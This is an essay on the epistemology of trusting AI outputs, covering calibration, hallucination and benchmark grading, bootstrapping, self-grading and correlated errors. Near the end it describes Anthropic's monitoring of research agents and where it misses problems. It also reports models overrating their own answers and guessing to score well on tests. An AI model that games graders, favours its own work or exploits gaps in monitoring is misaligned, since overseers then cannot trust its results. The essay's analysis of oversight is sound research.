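Many AI systems can attach a degree of confidence to each answer, which may help a user who cannot check even a sample of a system's results. If a chatbot gives one answer with 95 per cent confidence and another with 55 per cent, she might accept the first and look up the second. Whether this is a good policy depends on how closely the chatbot's confidence follows its accuracy, but her grounds for adopting it depend on her evidence that it does.

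### What makes a degree of confidence a good one

In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang looks for a version of reliabilism that covers degrees of confidence, which aren't simply true or false. The simplest version would measure how often the things a person considers more likely than not turn out to be true. Tang rejects it with the example of a city where it rains on 90 per cent of days. Someone who knows this gives every day next month a 51 per cent chance of rain, and it then rains every day. The simple version would count her as perfectly reliable, even though 51 per cent was far too low given what she knew.

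Tang uses an example to argue that confidence should not always match an event's objective chance. Jack is known to say what he knows to be true 60 per cent of the time and what he knows to be false the rest of the time. The objective chance that a particular statement of his is true may already be 1 or 0, but a listener who can't tell which should still be 60 per cent confident in it.

Calibration gives the right answer about Jack, because 60 per cent of what he says is true. To measure it, testers group a system's answers by confidence and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers:

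calibration error = (n₁/N) × |confidence₁ − accuracy₁| + (n₂/N) × |confidence₂ − accuracy₂| + …

Here n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of answers in the groups, and N is the total. Suppose a system answers 100 questions:

| **Confidence** | **Answers** | **Right** | **Accuracy** | **Weighted gap** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

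The calibration error is 0.09. The number doesn't show the direction of the error, which here is overconfidence.

The system was right 69 times out of 100. If it had given the same answers with 69 per cent confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but the user would not have known which answers to look up. With the overconfident system, she can look up the 40 less confident answers and find 16 mistakes, compared with about 12 in 40 answers chosen at random.

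Tang makes the same criticism of calibration using the example of a weather forecaster who knows that it rains on 20 per cent of days and forecasts a 20 per cent chance every day without looking at the latest data. The forecasts are calibrated but not very useful.

The Brier score takes both faults into account. For each answer, it is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower scores are better. On average, the system that always gives 69 per cent scores 0.214, slightly better than the overconfident system's 0.222. If the overconfident system gave 75 per cent instead of 90, it would score 0.209, the best of the three.

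Tang objects to defining justification by this score, because any confidence between 0 and 1 would count as less than perfectly justified. Someone who sees only the silhouette of what may be a horse should be fairly confident, but not certain, that it is one, and there is nothing wrong with her confidence.

On Pettigrew's own account, a confidence of 60 per cent is justified if claims held on the same grounds are true about 60 per cent of the time, and if the person has no fuller grounds that point to a different figure. *What is justified credence?* illustrates the need for the second condition with an urn of 50 white and 50 black balls, numbered 1 to 100. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white, but considers only the number and is 50 per cent confident that ball 73 is white. Her method is calibrated, but she ignores the colour she has seen.

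Pettigrew argues that Dunn's calibration account justifies exactly the same degrees of confidence as Tang's once it includes this condition. He then asks why anyone should care about matching a frequency, and answers that doing so makes a person's confidence as accurate as she can expect it to be. The Brier score shows why. If a proposition is true with probability p on a person's fullest grounds, a confidence of x has an expected score of:

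p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when x equals p. Looking at the ball helps because better grounds move p towards 0 or 1, which makes the remaining term, p(1 − p), smaller.

On this view, the system that always reports 69 per cent is at fault only if it has information that separates its good answers from its bad ones. Language models often have such information.

### Three ways to get a confidence figure

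One way to find out a language model's confidence is to look at the probability it gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a multiple-choice question, testers can take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1.

For open questions, the probability a model gives to a particular answer can't be used directly as its confidence, because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, therefore had Anthropic's models answer a question and then label their own answer "True" or "False", and used the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. When the largest model gave "True" a probability above 50 per cent, its answers were much more likely to be right than its answers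 in general. But the probabilities were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples.

Developers can also train a model to assess itself. Kadavath and colleagues had each model answer every question in a large trivia set 30 times. They then trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would be right. If 20 of the 30 attempts were right, for example, the target was two-thirds.

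The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, where they were mostly too low. Kadavath and colleagues also measured how well the predictions separated questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong, again using the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance. The largest model scored 0.86 on trivia but only 0.61 on completing passages of text. After training on that task as well, it scored 0.85 on it.

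The third way, and the easiest for an ordinary user, is to ask the model for a percentage. The model generates an answer such as "80 per cent" like any other text, and the figure may not match the model's internal probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which confidence obtained by prompting was less accurate than confidence read from the model's probabilities. It also cites evidence that careful prompts can produce calibrated percentages for short answers.

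A model's statements about its knowledge may not agree with its answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but answered that it did not know when the prompt first asked whether it knew. In another example, the same model answered that it did not know when asked directly, but gave a detailed, incorrect answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made the responses consistent in these examples, but they don't show how common the problem is.

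### What training does to calibration

Pre-training tends to produce calibrated probabilities because it penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives a continuation a probability of 90 per cent in cases where that continuation comes next only 75 per cent of the time. If we treat all other continuations as one alternative, the model's average penalty is −(0.75 ln 0.9 + 0.25 ln 0.1), or about 0.65. Lowering the probability to 75 per cent would reduce the average penalty to about 0.56.

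Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest pre-trained models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice questions. Calibration generally improved with model size, but it also depended on the form of the question. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the largest model chose that option too rarely and its calibration became much worse.

Later training can also harm calibration. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" compares the model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well with people or an automatic grader. The pre-trained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but its calibration got worse after this training.

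Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own models and largely corrected it on three tests by raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's probabilities less extreme. At their temperature of 2.5, probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent for two options become about 86 and 14 per cent. This doesn't change which answer gets the highest probability. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways this method cannot repair.

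More recent work suggests that the type of later training matters. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The pre-trained version and one trained further to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version that also went through direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model to favour whichever answer people preferred in a pair, and its objective does not reward accurate probabilities. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found the worst calibration in models trained this way.

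These results are evidence about a training method, and it would be risky to infer from them how well calibrated the leading models of 2026 are. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also predicts good calibration only for pre-trained models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, but many current models reason at length before answering.

Developers may be able to correct a model's confidence after training has made it less reliable. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the model's pre-trained version to do this, without changing the finished model's parameters. It also warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that can still be wrong.

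### Why models answer when they are unsure

A model could avoid many mistakes by answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. People call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace some of these mistakes to pre-training. Birthdays follow no general pattern, so a model can learn a person's birthday only from a text that mentions it. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much is missing from it. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, we should expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

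The proof assumes that the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text are roughly calibrated, as pre-training encourages them to be, so it doesn't show that every system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinating by answering only what it can with a calculator and a database of answers, and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucinations survive later training because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

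Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One admits ignorance on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right:

| | **Cautious model** | **Guessing model** |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 64 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 36 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 60 | 64 |
| Score with three points off per error | 60 | −44 |

The guessing model wins under ordinary grading, although more than a third of its answers are false. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of:

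p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is three points, as in the table. The paper gives two points, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. Testers could vary the threshold to see whether a model stops answering at the right point, without asking it for a percentage.

The argument shows that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but not how much this affects the models people use. Developers can train for other goals, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that later training has reduced some hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees about grading, but adds that the reward models used in training may also favour confident, wordy answers over accurate ones. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive.

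*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a way to measure how reliable people find a model, describes two other explanations as complementary to this one. One is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward agreement over truth. The other is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can answer every possible input correctly.

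The proof and Kalai and colleagues' claim that hallucination is avoidable can both be true, because they rely on different definitions of hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, so "I don't know" presumably counts too. A model that can't answer every question may still be able to avoid stating falsehoods.

### What people think a model knows

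Users may never see a model's internal confidence, even if it is informative. Steyvers and colleagues tested what people infer from a model's words alone. They showed 301 native English speakers in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers, usually with an explanation. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. Steyvers and colleagues read each model's confidence from its token probabilities, using the true-or-false method for the trivia questions. They did not show these figures to the participants.

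In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' own confidence, and for the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people were overconfident. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the area under the curve for each:

| | **Model's confidence** | **People's estimates** |
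|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia questions | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the models had a good deal of information about their own accuracy that their explanations did not pass on.

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of confidence in the answer (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with three lengths (long, short or just a statement of confidence). For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones.

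People responded to the stated confidence, but they also gave higher estimates when the explanations were longer. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones; they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence. Length could not be a sign of accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers set it by changing the prompt and showed the same answers with explanations of different lengths. It might be a sign of accuracy in ordinary use, though the experiment gives no reason to think so.

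Steyvers and colleagues then checked what would have happened if the wording had matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the estimates for which the two happened to match. People's calibration and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones both improved. They still did not answer more exam questions correctly, probably because most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A user who can look things up could benefit more.

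These estimates measure how reliable participants thought the answers were, not how reliable they had good grounds to think them. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Suppose a participant knew from reputable tests that a model usually got 80 per cent of such questions right, but didn't know how the researchers had chosen these ones. An estimate of 80 per cent would have been too high, but she would have had good grounds for it, unlike someone who gave the same estimate because the explanation was long.

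The models are also old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. The finding about length is more likely to hold for them, since it concerns how people read.

### Whether a confidence figure gives anyone grounds

Kadavath and colleagues argue that if a model gives calibrated answers when asked whether it can answer a question, it must have some knowledge of its own knowledge. They admit that the model might have learned only how hard questions are in general. To test this, they compared two models of about equal ability trained on different texts. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests that the predictions contain some information about the particular model.

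Even if the model has beliefs, whether its trained self-assessment gives it grounds for them depends partly on what grounds are. The self-assessment comes from a record of the model's successes and failures, but the finished model cannot consult that record. It is like Sally, who still believes that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman would accept that such a belief can be justified. BonJour would ask how the model differs from Norman, whose hunches are also accurate but who has no reason to trust them.

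A user needs her own grounds for trusting a system's confidence figure, because she can't tell from the figure alone how accurate the system's answers are. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96 per cent were right 93 per cent of the time. When GPT-3.5 gave similar probabilities, its answers were right only 55 per cent of the time.

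Suppose a model reports 90 per cent confidence in an answer. The user's evidence makes it 70 per cent probable that the model's confidence figures are calibrated for her type of question. If they are not, 60 per cent of its answers are right, whatever confidence it reports. The expected reliability of believing the answer is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.81. The reported 90 per cent gives her some reason to trust this answer more than one reported at 60 per cent, but she should not take it at face value.

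Measured calibration also depends on which questions the testers used. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80 per cent confidence, half about history and half about medicine. If 48 of the history answers and 32 of the medical ones are right, the model is perfectly calibrated over the whole test. But a patient who asks it only medical questions can expect about 64 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence to be right.

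Checking calibration takes more test cases than checking overall accuracy, because testers have to check each level of confidence separately. Spreading 200 answers evenly over ten levels leaves only 20 at each. A model whose "90 per cent" answers are right only 75 per cent of the time still has about a 9 per cent chance of getting at least 18 of those 20 right, which would make it look calibrated or even underconfident. With 200 answers at that level, it would almost never get 90 per cent right. The user could ask the model whether its confidence figures are accurate, but she would need a reason to trust that answer too.

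## Checking an AI system with itself or with another AI

A user who relies on a model's own statement that its confidence figures are accurate is bootstrapping. Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) gives the standard example of bootstrapping.

### The driver and the fuel gauge

In Vogel's example, a driver named Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. The gauge works well, but she has never checked it and doesn't know how reliable it is. One morning it shows a full tank, so she believes that the tank is full. She then infers that the gauge was right this time, since it shows a full tank and the tank is full. The next day it shows three-quarters, and she reasons in the same way. After 100 readings she has counted 100 successes, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

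Nobody would accept this as a test of the gauge, yet each step seems justified under Goldman's theory. Roxanne has good eyesight, so she is justified in believing that the needle points to "full". The gauge is reliable, so she is also justified in believing that the tank is full. Combining the two beliefs is simple deduction, and generalising from 100 cases is ordinary induction.

Roxanne can use "the tank is full" as data only if a reliable source can justify a belief even when the believer has no grounds for thinking the source reliable. Reliabilists have a good reason to want this premise, because it stops the regress of grounds. But Beddor points out that the reliability of a process usually depends on contingent facts about the world, which nobody can learn by reflection alone. Roxanne seems to have learned such a fact without ever checking the tank.

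Her record is worthless because she would have got the same one from any gauge. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally probable that the gauge is good (right 95 per cent of the time) or bad (right half the time). She could compare ten readings with her own beliefs about the tank, which come from the gauge, or with a dipstick that she lowers into the tank:

| **What she compares the gauge with** | **Chance of ten successes if it is good** | **Chance of ten successes if it is bad** | **Probability that it is good, after ten successes** |
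|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs she got from the gauge | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A dipstick | 60% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Ten successes are evidence for the good gauge only if a bad one would have been less likely to produce them.

Roxanne can still find evidence that the gauge is unreliable without a dipstick. If the needle swings from "full" to "empty" and back while the car is parked, at least one of the readings must be false. But a steady needle is weak evidence that the gauge is reliable, since the needle would also be steady if it were stuck on "full".

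### Easy knowledge and epistemic circularity

Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that the premise creates a problem even without a track record. In his example, a father shopping for a red table sees one, but his son worries that it may be a white table under red lights. The father answers that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it is not white under red lights.

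The deduction is valid, but the son is right to be dissatisfied. Suppose that of every 100 tables in the shop, ten are red, one is white under red lights, and the other 89 look some other colour. Before the father looked, the chance that the table was the white one under red lights was 1 per cent. Once he saw that it looked red, the chance rose to 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. The table's red appearance made the son's worry more probable, yet the father used it as a reason to dismiss that worry.

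A student who wonders whether a chatbot has invented a lawsuit can make the father's mistake. The chatbot says that a court decided the case in 1987, and the student concludes from this that the case is real.

Cohen's problem affects reliabilism and every other theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. These include the evidentialist view that the experience of seeing a dog supports the belief that there is a dog, even if the person has no beliefs about their eyesight.

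William Alston had already named the general pattern in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Roxanne's argument is epistemically circular, which means that she has to rely on the gauge to get her premises. It is not logically circular, because its conclusion, that the gauge is reliable, is not among those premises. Alston thought that an epistemically circular argument could still justify its conclusion, provided that the source is reliable and that nobody needs prior grounds for relying on it. He also saw that such an argument gives no help to someone who doubts the source, and that a fortune-teller could produce an equally good record for her crystal ball.

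### Where the reasoning should stop

One response is to deny that such a record supports anything. Michael Titelbaum calls procedures like Roxanne's "no-lose" investigations, because they can support the hypothesis but can never count against it. A reliabilist might try to reach the same conclusion by assessing the whole procedure instead of its steps. Checking a gauge against itself approves every gauge, so it looks like a bad way to find out which ones are reliable.

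Most cars have good gauges. If 95 per cent do, then 95 per cent of the drivers who reason like Roxanne reach a true conclusion, and by that measure her procedure is reliable. The program that called everyone healthy was similarly right about 98 per cent of the people screened. A reliabilist who wants to reject Roxanne's procedure therefore has to require more than a high share of true conclusions. He could require that the procedure also detect bad gauges.

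A second group of philosophers would require Roxanne to have grounds for trusting the gauge before she believes it, such as knowing that new cars nearly always have working gauges. If every source needs such grounds, the regress returns. Crispin Wright tries to limit the regress by arguing that people are entitled to trust certain basic sources without evidence. Even if he is right about eyesight, which nobody could do without, it is hard to see how his argument would extend to a particular chatbot.

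Prior grounds also solve only part of the puzzle. If Roxanne starts with good reason to be 90 per cent confident in the gauge, comparing it with itself 100 times should leave her at 90 per cent, and we still need the first response to explain why.

Others accept some circularity as unavoidable. Alston argued that nobody can show that sense perception in general is reliable without relying on the senses at some point. Michael Bergmann adds that this circularity is harmless for someone who has no doubts about a source and no reason to have any, but useless for someone who does doubt it, or should. I think this distinction is the most useful one for AI, because people who test an AI system are usually unsure of it, and they usually have other sources they can trust.

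### When a model grades its own answers

Developers often have language models grade answers because human graders are slow and expensive. Even when a model grades its own work, the grading can add new information. Checking an answer may be easier than finding it. For example, it is easier to multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051 than to find those factors from 8,051. A model that runs a program or consults an encyclopaedia can also check its answer against information from outside its own parameters.

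Without such aids, a model that checks its own answer is only running the same network a second time. This can catch slips, but if the model learned a wrong date from its training data, the second pass will probably miss the error.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. It then grades its answers, accepts all the right ones, and also accepts some of the wrong ones:

| **Wrong answers it accepts** | **Score it gives itself** | **Share of accepted answers that are right** |
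|---|---|---|
| None of 20 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 of 20 | 90% | 89% |
| All 20 | 100% | 80% |

The worse the model is at finding its mistakes, the higher its score. In the last row, the model is like Roxanne's gauge. The user cannot tell from a score of 100 per cent whether the model made no mistakes or failed to find the ones it made.

Models may also favour their own answers, but this is hard to establish because a model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. To separate bias from quality, *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from nine language models for more than 5,000 answers that human experts had also rated. It then estimated whether each model rated its own answers higher than the experts' ratings would predict.

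Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overrated their own answers. They also overrated answers from other models in the same family, so using a different grader from that family does not remove the bias. Both models are old, and the size of the effect may have changed. Comparing a model's grades with human ratings is still a good method, because the human ratings provide a standard that doesn't depend on the model's opinion of itself.

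### Two systems that agree

A second model from another developer seems to provide a more independent check than asking the first model again. It was trained differently, so it may know things the first model does not. Its agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. Let b be the share of questions that both get wrong. At least one system is wrong on 0.1 + 0.1 − b of the questions, so both are right on the remaining 0.8 + b. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so the systems agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. The probability that they are right, given that they agree, is therefore:

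(0.8 + b) / (0.8 + 2b)

If their errors are independent, b is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If they share all their errors, b is 10 per cent:

| | **Independent errors** | **Both wrong in 6% of cases** | **All errors shared** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| They disagree | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| Right when they agree | 98.8% | 93.5% | 90% |

In the last column, the second system adds no information, and neither would 20 more like it. Across the table, the systems agree more often as their agreement becomes less informative. If testers marked the second system's answers against the first's, it would score 82 per cent with independent errors, 92 per cent in the middle case and 100 per cent if all errors were shared, although its true accuracy is 90 per cent in every case.

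Someone who knows only how often the systems agree cannot tell which case she is in. Two systems that are each right 95.8 per cent of the time and make independent errors also agree on 92 per cent of questions. When these two agree, they are right 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 93.5 per cent for the pair in the middle column. To tell the pairs apart, she needs some questions whose answers she knows from another source.

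Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models that picked at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies.

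The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas b measures how often both are wrong. Some of the matching answers may also be correct. The best models are marked wrong on few questions, and some of those questions may have faulty answer keys, like the broken problems in the SWE-bench tests. If two models give the same correct answer to such a question, they are counted as sharing an error.

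Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had language models grade other models' answers and measured how much each grader's mistakes overlapped with those of the model it graded. Graders gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, so the favouritism that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found within model families seems to be part of a wider pattern.

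A grader can also be unreliable without favouring anyone. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models whether an AI system's response broke a given rule, presenting the rule either alone or within a longer set of rules. In one case, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old. The response called it generally safe, suggested trying it for a few weeks and did not recommend seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the response broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it considered the rule alone, but found no violation when the rule was part of OpenAI's much longer Model Spec.

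In each such contradiction, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Liao and colleagues found that graders were almost always more lenient with the longer set, and that contradictions became more frequent as it grew. Asking the models to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. Greater consistency is welcome, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, since a grader could miss the violation both times.

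### Asking the same model again

A user with only one model can ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If the model has no randomness, it will give the same answer each time, so repeating the question adds no evidence. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so each attempt can follow different reasoning, and a mistake in one may not recur in the next.

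Checking an AI system against itself can make its answers more accurate. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models solve each problem many times and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems.

Repeating a question only averages out errors that vary between attempts. Suppose a model gets an arithmetic problem right in 70 per cent of attempts. If a user takes the majority answer from five independent attempts, her chance of getting the right answer rises to about 84 per cent. Now suppose the model has a misconception about a historical event, and gives the right answer in only 10 per cent of attempts and the same wrong answer in the rest. Taking the majority of five lowers her chance of getting the right answer to less than 1 per cent, while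 the near-unanimous agreement makes the result look more reliable.

As with the gauge, disagreement is more informative than agreement. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so at least two had to be false, and a user could see this without knowing the real date. If it had given the same date three times, she would have learned that it answered this question consistently. That is some evidence of accuracy if she knows that its consistent answers to such questions are usually right, which she would have to learn by checking some of them another way.

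### Anthropic's index of its own research

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company's R&D Automation Index rates tasks on a scale that the research group Epoch AI developed, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

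Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. They had real work to rate, so the figure is not as empty as Roxanne's record. But any tendency to overstate Claude's contribution would inflate the index, and much of the work lies just below the line between AL3 and AL4. Suppose that 10 per cent of the work is truly at AL4 and 80 per cent is at AL3. If the raters wrongly promoted one in five AL3 tasks to AL4 and never made the opposite mistake, they would report 10 + 0.2 × 80, or 26 per cent, at AL4. Nobody has shown that they make this mistake, and they might equally understate Claude's role. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic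 acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

The same announcement described how Anthropic monitors its research agents, about 30,000 of which are working at any time. Raj reports that one monitor examines every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions Anthropic analysed from August. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers read about 50 of the most serious cases. These cases can show how often the flags are false alarms, but the reviewers would also need to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts to find out what the system missed.

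Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several other organisations inside the company as an outside check. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they are to have access to internal systems and data comparable to what employees have. Their tasks include verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring key measurements. If they can examine the work behind the index as well as the ratings, they could supply the independent information the index lacks.

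METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined what Anthropic's February risk report said about the dangers of automated research and found its argument inadequately supported. Anthropic's arrangement with METR could therefore produce conclusions unwelcome to the company, so it was not a no-lose investigation.

In November, METR published a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the change.

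This supports the claim that Claude contributes a good deal to the research, but METR did not set out to check whether 26 per cent was the right figure. It also relied on data that Anthropic supplied, and warned that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the redacted details could help competitors go faster. According to Globaia, METR itself concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

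Comparing the models' ratings with those of human experts would be a more direct check of the index, and a fairly cheap one. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic's advice on safety tests includes comparing AI graders with human experts in this way. Outside experts could rate a random sample of 400 of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings. If the true share of AL4 work were 26 per cent and the experts rated the tasks correctly, there would be a 95 per cent chance that their figure fell between about 22 and 30 per cent, which is easily precise enough to tell 26 per cent from 10.

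## Which condition should settle what people believe and do

An independent check improves people's evidence about a system, but they often have to act before anyone has made one. The police commander's trial and her doubts about whether it resembled real incidents together support a reliability of 91.6 per cent for her officer's reading of the radiation map. Suppose real incidents differ only slightly from the trial, and the officer is in fact right 97 per cent of the time. She has to decide whether his belief that a room is clear is enough reason to send a team into it.

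### When an output is good enough to act on

Let B be the benefit of acting on a belief that turns out to be right, and C the cost of acting on one that turns out to be wrong, both compared with holding back. If the belief is right with probability r, the expected value of acting is:

rB − (1 − r)C

This is above zero only if r is greater than C/(C + B). If sending in the team does one unit of good when the room is clear and 19 units of harm when it is not, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 per cent.

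The commander doesn't know r, but she can use her expected reliability instead, because the value of acting rises in a straight line with r. Her evidence leaves two main possibilities:

| | **Probability** | **Reliability** | **Expected value of acting** |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial resembled real incidents | 80% | 99.5% | +0.90 |
| There is a serious mismatch | 20% | 60% | −7.00 |
| Average | | 91.6% | −0.68 |

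Acting would probably do good, but she should hold back because the less likely outcome is so much worse. She should also try to learn more. If she knew in advance whether there was a mismatch, she would act only when there was none, and gain an average of 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72 units per incident.

At the actual reliability of 97 per cent, she would gain 0.97 − 0.03 × 19, or 0.40 units, per incident by acting. She loses this gain by holding back, but she cannot tell this from her evidence.

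### Four views of the commander's choice

If only objective reliability matters, the commander should act. People consult a source to get the truth, and someone lying injured in the room needs a process that works, whatever evidence the commander has about it. The drawback is that luck plays a role, as it does for Renée, the demon's victim. Goldman's own theory is more complicated, because the commander's doubts about her trial might count as a defeater.

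If only her grounds matter, she should hold back. Imagine a second commander who has the same evidence but whose officer is right only 85 per cent of the time. Neither commander can tell which of the two she is, so they could not follow a rule that required one to act and the other to hold back. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* makes the related point that calculating measures of accuracy requires the right answers, which people don't have when they decide. The drawback of considering only the commander's grounds is that this does nothing to protect the people harmed by errors when good evidence is misleading.

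A third view requires both conditions, because each excludes failures that the other allows. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) defends a version of this view for communities. Hila argues that reliable transmission of information and an understanding of the reasons behind it are jointly necessary and sufficient for collective rationality, but that only understanding produces knowledge. Hila worries that people who get reliably correct answers from language models will lose the habit of understanding them.

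Requiring both conditions gives the commander no more guidance than requiring grounds alone, because she can find out whether the officer is reliable only by getting more evidence about him.

On the remaining view, the two conditions answer different questions. Objective reliability is about how good a process is, while grounds bear on how someone should proceed without knowing how good it is. It is therefore consistent to hold that the officer's reading is good enough to act on and that the commander is right not to act on it yet.

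The views also differ about a user in the opposite position, whose evidence supports 97 per cent although the process is right only 91.6 per cent of the time:

| **What matters** | **Evidence supports 91.6%, in fact 97%** | **Evidence supports 97%, in fact 91.6%** |
|---|---|---|
| Only objective reliability | Act | Hold back |
| Only grounds | Hold back | Act |
| Both | Hold back | Hold back, though the user can't tell |
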